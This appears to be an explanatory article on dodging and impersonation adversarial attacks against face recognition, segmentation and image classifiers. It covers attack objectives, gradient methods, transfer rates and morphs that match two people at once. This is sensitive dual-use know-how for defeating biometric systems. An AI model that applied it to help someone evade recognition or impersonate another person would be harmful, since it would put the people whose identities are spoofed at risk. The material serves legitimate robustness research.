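# Dodging and Impersonation Attacks on Recognition and Segmentation Models

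## What dodging and impersonation attacks are

Dodging and impersonation attacks alter the input to a computer-vision model to make its output wrong. A dodging attack succeeds when the model fails to recognize the input correctly, as when a face recognizer no longer matches a photograph to the person in it. An impersonation attack succeeds when the model identifies the input as something else, normally something the attacker chose in advance, as when a face recognizer matches a photograph of one person to a particular other person. Both terms come from face recognition. The nearest equivalents elsewhere in machine learning are "untargeted" and "targeted" attacks.

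Dodging and impersonation attacks both produce adversarial examples. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, describe an adversarial example as a correctly classified input plus a small, carefully computed change that makes the model's output wrong. In their example, a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers also count visible changes, such as printed glasses or face paint worn by an attacker, because a human observer would still see the same face. The attacker makes the change after training, when the model is already in use. Corrupting the training data ("poisoning") is a separate kind of attack.

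In a dodging attack, a person tries to keep a face recognition system from identifying her, for example when she walks past a surveillance camera. An impersonation attack requires the system to mistake her for a particular person, such as the owner of a phone she wants to unlock. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), the source of both terms, gives similar examples and adds two less obvious ones. People with no criminal intent might dodge to protect their privacy, and an impersonator might try to confuse the police by having surveillance systems in several distant places report her presence at once. A face recognition researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once dressed as the television character Ron Swanson, with a wig, makeup and a false moustache, and could no longer unlock a phone that normally recognized the researcher's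 face. This was an example of dodging, whereas impersonation would have meant unlocking the actor's phone.

### How a face recognizer works

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes a recognizer as a chain of steps. A detector finds the face in the picture, an alignment step brings the eyes and other landmarks into a standard position, and a neural network then extracts the features that the system compares. Everything before that network, including cropping and resizing, is the front end. It matters to an attacker who controls only the original photograph, or only her own appearance, because her alterations have to survive it.

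The network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a vector that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. The system compares two photographs by measuring how close their embeddings are. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) gives the usual rule, under which the system decides that two images show the same person if the distance is below a threshold, and different people otherwise. Many systems measure similarity instead of distance, so they declare a match when the score is above the threshold.

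The operator chooses that threshold, usually by setting a false accept rate. *Recognizing Disguised Faces* (Dhamecha, Singh and colleagues, 2014) defines a false accept as a pair of different people that the system classifies as a match. The false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly matches. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sets its threshold at a rate of 0.001, or one wrong match per thousand such pairs. A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine users. Sharif and colleagues used a network that recognized 143 people and accepted an answer only if its probability exceeded a threshold. At 0.90, the network accepted 92% of genuine users with a false accept rate of 0.4%. When they made the threshold strict enough to eliminate false accepts, it accepted only 41% of genuine users, which they judged unusable. A stricter threshold makes impersonation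 harder, because the attacker must resemble the target more closely, but it makes dodging easier, because a smaller change is enough to prevent a match. An attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that reach the attack's goal, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold, the goal and the reference image against which the system compared each input.

A phone performs one-to-one verification, comparing the face in front of it with the owner's stored face to decide whether they match. A surveillance system performs one-to-many identification, comparing a face with a gallery of stored images or embeddings of known people. The same threshold produces more false matches in identification because each search makes many comparisons. At a false accept rate of 0.001, which is tolerable for a phone, a single search through a gallery of 10,000 strangers would return ten false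 matches on average.

Papers do not always keep the distinction between closed-set and open-set recognition separate from the previous one. In a closed-set system, as Tong and colleagues define it, everyone the system has to recognize was in the training data, and the network picks one name from a fixed list. An open-set system compares embeddings of people who were never in training. Nazari and colleagues treat identification and closed-set recognition as the same thing, while Tong and colleagues separate them. Separating them seems better because a police search of a gallery is both one-to-many and open-set.

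What counts as a successful dodge depends on whether the system is closed-set or open-set. A closed-set system without a threshold always matches the face to somebody, so a successful dodger is identified as another person. Sharif and colleagues had this case in mind when they defined dodging as having one's face "misidentified as any other arbitrary face". An open-set system can also return no match, which is enough for a dodge to succeed.

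### What the attacker knows and what she may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can compute directly which pixel changes will raise or lower a given score. In a black-box attack, she has neither. She can query the model repeatedly and learn from its outputs, or she can compute the altered image on a surrogate, a model she does have access to, and hope that it also works on the target model. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Guesmi and colleagues call transfer attacks "grey-box", whereas Tong and colleagues, like most others, classify them as black-box.

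The drop in an attack's success rate when the attacker works through surrogate models varies widely. Tong and colleagues ran dodging attacks on closed-set recognizers, first with full knowledge of the model and then with surrogates that had different architectures and were trained on different photographs of the same people. Faint noise over the whole image succeeded against the VGGFace recognizer in 94% of cases with full knowledge and 40% with surrogates. A pattern confined to eyeglass frames succeeded against an ArcFace-family recognizer in 100% of cases with full knowledge and 6% with surrogates.

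The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make to the input. It is usually a cap on the change to any single pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise attack just mentioned had a budget of 8. The eyeglass attack had the full 255, but only inside the frames, so the two budgets are not comparable. Some attacks have no such cap. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, Khedr, Xiong and He (2023) use a generative network to alter attributes of the face itself, and judge the result by whether it still looks like a realistic picture of the same person.

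### Where the terms come from

The pairing of "dodging" with "impersonation" goes back to Sharif and colleagues in 2016. *Adversarial Generative Nets*, a 2018 paper by much the same team (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues), linked the terms to the general vocabulary of targeted (impersonation) and untargeted (dodging) attacks. Many others, including Khedr and colleagues, have since used "impersonation" as a synonym for "targeted" and "dodging" for "untargeted".

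Both goals predate the 2016 paper by Sharif and colleagues. Dhamecha and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a disguise lets people hide their own identity or impersonate someone else. The use of "dodging" in this sense seems to start with the 2016 paper, though the word is so ordinary that an earlier use would not be surprising. Sharif and colleagues said their attack was new because a person could wear it without attracting attention. They adapted earlier work on image classifiers to compute the impersonation attacks.

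Researchers in biometrics, the wider field of recognizing people by their bodies, still use their own terms for these attacks. Kilany and Mahfouz write of obfuscation and impersonation. *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (2021) uses concealment and impersonation, and the University of Reading's *Spotting the Impostor* calls the two kinds of attacker the concealer and the impostor. All of these terms correspond fairly closely to dodging and impersonation.

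The terms "evasion" and "spoofing" are less reliable because their meanings vary. In a test of software meant to detect disguises and masks, NIST used "evasion" for trying not to look like oneself, which is dodging. In machine-learning security, however, an evasion attack is any attack on a finished model, as opposed to poisoning, so the term also includes impersonation. Kilany and Mahfouz use it this way. An article on makeup in SPIE Newsroom, an optics society's publication, uses "spoofing" for taking on another person's appearance and contrasts it with obfuscation. The forensic lexicon entry in NIST's *Spoofing* covers both an impostor who wants to pass for someone else and one who wants the system to miss his existing entry in the gallery.

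### Recognition is not detection

The word "detection" causes a more consequential confusion. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, write that dodging attacks "aim only to avoid detection", and Tong and colleagues at one point call the same goal "circumvention of detection". In computer vision, unlike in everyday English, detection means the step that finds a face in the picture, before anyone asks whose face it is. Neither team attacks that step. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attack recognition by optimizing patterns of stripes and chevrons for painting on the face. They first run a face detector over each photograph, then add the pattern to the face it has found and adjust the pattern to make the embeddings less similar.

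Sharif and colleagues treated hiding from the face detector as a separate attack, which they called the invisibility attack. They tested it on the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used, and hid the face in 19 of 20 photographs, although the changes were noticeable. They had good reasons for treating it separately. Detectors depend less on particular training data, so a trick that works on one may work on others. Hiding also avoids shifting blame onto somebody else. And at an airport checkpoint, a wrong name could well raise an alarm, while an undetected face would not.

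Some attacks work only if the face detector still finds the altered face. Nazari and colleagues require every altered face to pass the detector, since an image that fails there never reaches the comparison step.

### Segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a label, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel of an image. The usual score is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that have the label in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number that have it in at least one of the two. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes. A perfect segmentation scores 1, and an attacker who wants to cause general damage tries to push the score towards 0.

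Researchers who attack segmentation models usually call their attacks targeted or non-targeted. "Dodging" and "impersonation" are face recognition terms that apply to this work by analogy. The analogy fits reasonably well for the basic distinction between removing the true label and producing a chosen one. It fits less well in other respects, because "pedestrian" is a class that many people share rather than an identity, and because an attack can succeed on half of a pedestrian's pixels and fail on the rest, while a face either matches or doesn't.

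### The attacker's purpose and the form of the objective

Much of this vocabulary refers to two different things, the attacker's purpose and the form of the objective. Her purpose is either to avoid being recognized or to be taken for a particular person. The objective is the quantity that her software raises or lowers while it alters the image, and it can push the output away from the true answer or pull it towards a chosen one. "Concealment" and "obfuscation" describe a purpose, while "untargeted" and "targeted", strictly speaking, describe a form. "Dodging" and "impersonation" are used for both. This causes no confusion when purpose and form match, as in the work of Borsukiewicz and colleagues, who want privacy and push the embedding away from the wearer's own.

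An attacker's purpose can differ from the objective used to carry out the attack. A person who only wants to stay anonymous can use impersonation to dodge recognition, by having her photograph altered until its embedding approaches that of a chosen stranger. In segmentation, an attacker who wants a pedestrian to vanish may push the pedestrian's pixels towards the label "road". Whether reaching the chosen output also means leaving the true one depends on the system. A classifier that gives a single answer cannot give both, but a face recognition system can match the altered image to both the stranger and the true person if both stored faces lie within the match threshold.

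An attacker's goal can be more specific than simple dodging or impersonation. Nazari and colleagues cite a news story about a lawyer whose firm represented clients in litigation against a company, which allegedly used face recognition to keep the lawyer out of its venues. Dodging would be useless if the lawyer's altered face matched a colleague from the same firm, who might be barred as well. Nazari and colleagues therefore describe an attack by two lists, the people whom the altered face should match and the people whom it must not match. Textbook dodging puts only the attacker on the second list, while textbook impersonation puts only the target on the first. Impersonation therefore doesn't require the altered face to stop matching the attacker. That doesn't matter when unlocking a stranger's phone, but a wanted criminal who applies online for a licence in someone else's name, another of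 their examples, needs an entry on both lists. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) noted that few researchers had studied how the two goals relate.

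## How the two goals are written as formulas, and when one implies the other

Most dodging and impersonation attacks are optimization problems. The two types optimize different quantities in opposite directions, and both stay within the perturbation budget.

### Objectives for a closed-set classifier

For a classifier, the usual quantity is the cross-entropy loss, the same measure of error that developers minimize when they train the network. For a single label it has a simple form, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as

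$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $y$ for image $x$. The loss on the true label is about 0.1 when its probability is 0.9, and rises to 4.6 when the probability falls to 0.01.

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its true label, $x'$ the altered image and $\epsilon$ the budget. A dodging attack raises the loss on the true label:

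$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

For an impersonation attack, the attacker first picks another label $t$, and her software lowers the loss on that label:

$$\min_{x'} \; J(x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value. Some attacks cap the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the others change little.

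An attack can make progress on these objectives without succeeding. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) start from an image that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and require $f(x') \neq y$ for an untargeted attack and $f(x') = t$ for a targeted one. A classifier with 1,000 labels can still rank the true label first at a probability of 0.05 if every other label has less. The loss has then risen a good deal, but the dodge has failed. Kurakin and colleagues therefore warn that none of their methods guarantees a wrong answer.

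Tong and colleagues add a mask to the objectives. The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the change $\delta$, so that the altered image is $x + M\delta$ and only the pixels under a one can change. The same formula therefore covers both their noise attack, with ones everywhere, and their eyeglass attack, with ones only inside the frames. For a single pattern that has to work on many faces, they maximize the smallest loss in the batch:

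$$\max_{\delta} \; \min_{i} \; J(x_i + M\delta, \, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The subscript $p$ stands for either way of measuring the change. The attack is much harder when several faces share one pattern. Dodging with eyeglass frames computed with full knowledge of the closed-set VGGFace recognizer succeeded in 99% of cases when each face had its own pattern, and in 23% when twenty faces shared one.

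### Objectives for open-set matching

An open-set recognizer has no list of labels, so the attacker works on the distance between embeddings. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a collection of robustness tests for face recognizers, scale every embedding $f(x)$ to length 1 and define the distance between two photographs as

$$D(x_1, x_2) = \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert_2^2$$

The recognizer declares a match when $D$ is below its threshold. If $r$ is another photograph of the attacker and $v$ a photograph of the victim, the objectives are

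$$\text{dodging:} \;\; \max_{x'} D(x', r) \qquad\qquad \text{impersonation:} \;\; \min_{x'} D(x', v)$$

again within the budget. In segmentation, attackers apply the classifier's losses to every pixel and combine the results.

Yang and colleagues define the attack success rate for both goals as the share of pairs that the recognizer gets wrong after the attack. Each pair of photographs shows the same person for dodging and two different people for impersonation. An impersonation success rate computed this way compares the altered image only with the victim, so it doesn't measure whether the image still matches the attacker.

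Researchers do not agree on which reference photograph to use for dodging. Yang and colleagues use a second photograph of the attacker, as do Tong and colleagues. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* uses the source image, which is the photograph that the attacker alters. This choice can change whether dodging or impersonation is easier.

### How the software finds the change

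An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_x J$, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

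The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every pixel value moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss on the true label. For the targeted version, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the untargeted one, the attacker puts in the chosen label and reverses the sign:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t))$$

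Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's strength with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average absolute value of $m$, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Yang and colleagues crop faces to 112 by 112 pixels. A color photograph of that size has 37,632 values, so tens of thousands of imperceptible changes can add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel on average.

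For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the one-step method finds the exact worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), in which Carlini and Wagner presented a stronger attack, notes that the one-step method aims for speed and not for the smallest possible change. Kurakin and colleagues took many short steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

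$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)) \right\}$$

The clipping function sets any pixel outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. Their step size $\alpha$ was 1, and they used 20 steps for a budget of 16. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes it as starting from a random point near the original image and then taking clipped steps.

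Kurakin and colleagues also preferred to choose the target label, because ImageNet, the photograph collection they used, has many similar categories. An untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They therefore targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image, which produced errors such as a dog labeled as an airplane.

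The iterated attack has a weakness when the attacker works through a surrogate, because the changes fit the surrogate too closely. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by adding momentum, a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu \, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The number $\mu$ sets how much of the past total carries over, and when it is zero the method reduces to the plain iteration. The division keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total. An impersonation attack uses the gradient of $J(x_k, t)$ and subtracts the step. Dong and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on the image classifier Inception v3 and also tested them on Inception v4. The one-step attack fooled v3 in 72.3% of cases and v4 in 28.2%. The iterated attack reached 100% on v3 but only 22.8% on v4, while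 adding momentum kept the 100% on v3 and raised the rate on v4 to 48.8%.

For open-set face recognition, Yang and colleagues replace the loss in these methods with the embedding distance $D$ and change nothing else. The steps have a plus sign for dodging and a minus sign for impersonation. If the reference for dodging is the unaltered source image, the distance starts at zero, its minimum, where the gradient of the squared distance is also zero, so there is no direction for the first step. A random start solves this problem. So does adding an impersonation loss to the objective, as *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* does, because that loss pulls the image away from its starting point.

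### Why a single label makes impersonation a kind of dodging

When a classifier gives one label per image, every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The target $t$ differs from the true label $y$ by definition, so if $f(x') = t$, then $f(x') \neq y$. The converse is false because the classifier can give $x'$ a label that is neither $y$ nor $t$. The same holds for a closed-set face recognizer with a threshold. If it accepts someone wearing printed glasses as a colleague, it has not accepted her as herself, but she can also dodge recognition without impersonating anyone if the system rejects every name.

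So within a given budget, the best possible untargeted attack works on at least as many images as the best possible targeted one. For any single image, the smallest change that produces a wrong label is the smallest change needed to reach the easiest wrong label. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against all the wrong labels and reported results for the easiest target, which is in effect an untargeted result, and for the hardest. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the easiest label took a change with a Euclidean length of 0.78 in their faster setting and the hardest took 1.99, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

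The guarantee applies to the best possible attacks, which real software may not find. An untargeted attack can search poorly and fail on an image where a targeted attack succeeds. A published table can therefore be correct even if it shows a slightly higher success rate for targeted attacks.

### Why it fails under top-five scoring

Many image-classification results use top-five scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five most probable. An attacker may get her chosen label ranked first while the true label stays second, in which case top-five scoring still counts the answer as correct.

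This happens often with attacks that keep the change as small as possible. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty, and Zhang and Wu give the penalty as

$$\max\left(0, \; \max_{c \neq t} z_c - z_t\right)$$

where $z_c$ is the network's raw score for label $c$. The penalty reaches zero as soon as the target's score equals the highest of the others. From then on, the software has no reason to push the true label any lower, and every reason to save on pixel changes.

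Zhang and Wu measured where ResNet-50 ranked the true label after an attack. With 30 steps per trial, Carlini and Wagner's attack put the chosen label first in 99.9% of cases, but the true label was still in the top five in 50.5%. With 1,000 steps per trial, the attack found smaller changes to the image and put the chosen label first every time, but it left the true label in the top five in 87% of cases, at an average rank of 2.6. An untargeted PGD attack of ten steps, which changed the image much more, left the true label in the top five in only 6.7% of cases.

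To fix this, they chose all five labels and their order, excluding the true label. If such an attack succeeds, the true label cannot be among the first five, so the targeted attack again counts as an untargeted one too.

### Why it fails in open-set matching

In face verification, a successful impersonation does not guarantee successful dodging, because the system compares the image with each stored photograph separately. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* describes two decision boundaries, one around the attacker and one around the victim, and calls images that fall inside both "multi-identity samples". In the paper's black-box experiments, most images that successfully impersonated the victim still matched the attacker.

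A gallery search that returns only the nearest stored face, however, again produces a single name, so an image identified as the victim is not also identified as the attacker. Tong and colleagues describe open-set identification in this form. If the search returns a list of candidates, both names can appear on it, much as in top-five scoring.

Some attackers want the double match. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, 2019) considers a person who wants to enter a building under an accomplice's name. The two prepare a portrait that resembles both of them and have it stored as the accomplice's. The portrait passes inspection because it looks like the accomplice, and the system then admits the other person as well.

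### The geometry of a double match

Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions, and the similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for embeddings at right angles. If a recognizer has a cosine threshold of 0.3, two photographs match when the angle between their embeddings is below about 72.5 degrees.

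Suppose the attacker's enrolled embedding and the victim's are 90 degrees apart. This is realistic, because Andrews and colleagues found that the angles between different people's photographs cluster around 90 degrees. Suppose also that the altered image's embedding starts at the attacker's and moves along the shortest path towards the victim's. Impersonation succeeds once it has moved 17.5 degrees, which leaves it 72.5 degrees from the victim's. Dodging succeeds only after it has moved 72.5 degrees. Over the 55 degrees in between, the image matches both people.

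No other direction gives a shorter dodge, because the image starts at the center of the attacker's region, equally far from the edge on every side.

If two people's embeddings are at right angles, the midpoint of the path between them is 45 degrees from each. *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) calculates such a point by adding the two embeddings and scaling the sum to length 1, and calls an image with this embedding a worst-case morph. The overlap, where an image matches both people, disappears only if the cosine threshold is above 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, because the midpoint then matches neither person.

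Actual thresholds are far lower. Yang and colleagues set their thresholds on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, and list them as squared distances. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance. Their fifteen research models have squared-distance thresholds from 1.083 to 1.683, which correspond to cosines from about 0.46 down to 0.16. The table converts five of these thresholds, again assuming that the attacker's and victim's embeddings are at right angles and that the path starts at the attacker's enrolled embedding.

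| Recognizer | Distance threshold (Yang and colleagues) | Cosine threshold | Impersonation succeeds after | Dodging succeeds after | Width of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 1.083 | 0.46 | 27.3° | 62.7° | 35.4° |
| SphereFace-IR | 1.277 | 0.36 | 21.2° | 68.8° | 47.6° |
| ArcFace | 1.432 | 0.28 | 16.5° | 73.5° | 57.0° |
| ResNet50 | 1.618 | 0.19 | 11.0° | 79.0° | 68.0° |
| MobileNet | 1.683 | 0.16 | 9.1° | 80.9° | 71.8° |

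All fifteen models have a wide overlap, so the double match is normal. An operator could not easily prevent double matches with a stricter threshold. Andrews and colleagues measured angles between photographs of the same person centered at roughly 40 to 60 degrees, depending on the recognizer, so a threshold below 45 degrees would reject many genuine users.

A point on the sphere need not correspond to any picture of a face, so there may be no face image whose embedding falls in the overlap. Andrews and colleagues tested this by making images that should match two people. Blending two portraits worked, and so did generating a face from a point between their embeddings. Searching photographs for a real third person who resembles both could also work, but only with an implausibly large collection.

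### A different reference photograph

The path above begins at the enrolled photograph. An attacker at a camera presents a new picture of her face, which already differs somewhat from the stored one. Suppose the similarity between them is 0.6, an angle of 53.1 degrees. This is only 19.4 degrees inside the 72.5-degree threshold, so dodging takes as little as 19.4 degrees instead of 72.5 if the altered embedding moves directly away from the enrolled one. Impersonation still takes 17.5 degrees if the victim lies at right angles to the new photograph. The gap between the two goals can therefore shrink from 55 degrees to 1.9 with the same recognizer and threshold.

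If the two photographs match slightly less well at the start, with a similarity below 0.57 (an angle of about 55 degrees), dodging becomes the shorter path. That angle lies within the range of 40 to 60 degrees in which Andrews and colleagues found the centers for same-person pairs, so ordinary variation in lighting or pose could make either attack the shorter one. Dodging will tend to look harder in a test that uses the source image as the reference than in one that uses a second photograph. Yang and colleagues write that impersonation is generally harder than dodging, though in their measurements the attack with the smaller minimum pixel budget differed between recognizers.

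An image can match both people even when there is a short path to dodging. If the enrolled photograph is also at right angles to the victim, and the image moves straight from the new photograph towards the victim, its similarity to the enrolled photograph is 0.6 times the cosine of the angle traveled. This similarity falls below 0.3 only after 60 degrees, so the image matches both people between 17.5 and 60 degrees.

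An attacker who aims at both goals together can take a much shorter path. If the new photograph is at (1, 0, 0), the victim at (0, 1, 0) and the enrolled photograph at (0.6, 0, 0.8), the nearest point with a similarity of 0.3 to both the victim and the enrolled photograph is about (0.904, 0.300, −0.303), which is 25 degrees from the start. Just beyond that point, the image matches the victim and no longer matches the attacker. This path towards the victim and away from the enrolled photograph is less than half as long as the direct one. This is a good reason to combine the two losses in one objective, although *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* reports that they partly conflict when the attack has to transfer.

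These angles measure how far the embedding has to move, whereas the pixel budget limits the change to the image, and the network does not convert one into the other at a fixed rate. Pixel changes of the same size may turn the embedding by 5 degrees in one direction and 30 in another, and the rates differ between photographs and between recognizers. Gradient steps also do not follow the shortest path on the sphere. A dodging attacker can move the embedding in whichever direction needs the least pixel change, while an impersonator must move it toward a particular victim, so 19 degrees of dodging could well need a smaller budget than 17 degrees of impersonation.

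## Image classification: any wrong label or one chosen label

Researchers have studied dodging and impersonation longest on image classifiers, where the two are called untargeted and targeted attacks. They usually test these attacks on networks trained on ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

An attacker with full access to an image classification network can make it give either some wrong label or a specific one the attacker chooses. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner altered 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. They wrote three attacks, each using a different measure of the change to the image. They also compared an average wrong label with the easiest and hardest, which they estimated from 100 random labels. All three attacks succeeded every time, so the labels differed only in the size of the change they required.

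| Measure of the change | Easiest label | Average label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel value (scale of 0 to 255) | about 1 | about 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| Euclidean length (pixel values from 0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The hardest label required 2.5 times as much change to the image as the easiest by the first measure, about 7 times as much by the second and over 100 times as much by the third. When the change to each pixel was capped, even the hardest label needed far less than the budget of 16 common in transfer studies.

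Faster methods were worse at producing a chosen label. The one-step fast gradient sign method always produced some wrong label, but it produced an average target in only 2% of cases and the hardest target in none, even though Carlini and Wagner searched for the best step size. The iterated version produced an average target in 99% of cases and the hardest target in 98%.

### Chosen labels rarely transfer

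The gap is much larger when the attacker has to use a surrogate. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested both goals on VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets of different depths. The test used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, with hand-picked target labels unrelated to the picture. The changes to the images were large, with a root mean square of about 23 on the scale of 0 to 255, more than a cap of 16 would allow.

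Untargeted images computed on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Targeted images always produced the chosen label on the network used to compute them, but only 0% to 4% did so on a different network. Larger changes to the images did not raise that rate, and the best rate reached only 10% even when a target among the five most probable labels counted as a success.

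Liu and colleagues got better results by computing the change on four networks at once and testing it on the fifth. The share of targeted images that the fifth network gave the chosen label rose to between 11% and 46%, with a root mean square change of about 30. Untargeted images computed the same way fooled the fifth network 94% to 100% of the time, with a change of about 17.

They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service with its own set of labels, and judged the returned labels by eye. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For images computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%, so a targeted image that misses its target can still work as an untargeted one. One photograph of a dog sled, altered towards "rose hip", was labelled "cherry", "branch"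 and "fruit".

### Leaving one region and entering another

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. An untargeted attack succeeds if it moves an image out of the region of its true label, no matter where the image ends up. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region of one chosen label, and it transfers to a second network only if that network has the region in roughly the same place.

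Liu and colleagues mapped some of these regions. They took a photograph of an anemone fish, moved it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded each network's label at every point on the resulting plane. The edge of the true label's region was in nearly the same place for all five networks, but further out the networks gave different wrong labels. This fits the transfer results. A change that takes the image out of the correct region on one network will probably do so on another, but the label it gets there depends on the network.

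No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane. A targeted attack confined to that plane would therefore fail for at least 97.9% of labels, no matter how large the change. A one-step attack is even more restricted, because it can only move along a single line.

For targeted attacks, they drew a second plane through an image computed on four networks. The target label's regions lined up well across those four. ResNet-101, which they had left out, had a much smaller region for the target with nearly the same center. An image just inside the region on the four networks could easily fall outside it on ResNet-101, so a targeted attack should push well past the point where it first succeeds. The maps are only suggestive, though, because they are flat slices around one photograph in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions.

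### More iterations and a different loss

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued that targeted transfer looked worse than it was because researchers stopped their attacks too early. Most had used 20 iterations or fewer, as in untargeted work, where attacks reach their best transfer rate quickly. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks keep improving for much longer. They also found that randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient calculation helped a great deal, probably because it stops the change from fitting the surrogate too closely. Momentum alone made little difference to targeted transfer, although it had more than doubled Dong and colleagues' untargeted transfer rate.

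Their other proposal was to replace the cross-entropy loss. Let $z_j$ be the network's raw score, or logit, for label $j$, and $p_j$ the probability that it computes from the scores. For a target $t$, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's score is

$$\frac{\partial J(x', t)}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

The slope is −0.99 when the target's probability is 0.01 but only −0.001 when the probability reaches 0.999, so the gradient fades as the attack succeeds on the surrogate. In an untargeted attack, the gradient grows instead, because the slope for the true label, $-1 + p_y$, moves from nearly 0 towards −1 as that label loses probability.

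The logit loss simply uses the target's score:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The slope is constant, so the software can keep raising the score long after the surrogate has accepted the target label.

The fading slope is probably not the whole explanation, because the sign function in these attacks discards the size of the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

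$$\nabla_x J(x', t) = (1 - p_t)\left(\sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_t\right), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t}$$

The factor $1 - p_t$ does not affect the sign unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that this rounding made gradients vanish in 32-bit arithmetic on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that makes the scores very large.

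The logit loss only raises the target label's score on the surrogate, while cross-entropy also lowers the scores of the highest-scoring other labels. Those labels may be different on another network, so some of that lowering may not help the attack there.

Measurements in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) support continuing to widen the margin, which is the target label's lead over other labels in raw score. On ResNet-50, cross-entropy quickly raised the scores of the target and its two closest competing labels in the first few iterations, but then the margin stalled. The logit loss kept widening the margin, and attacks using it transferred much better to VGG-16, although over many iterations it also raised the scores of other wrong labels.

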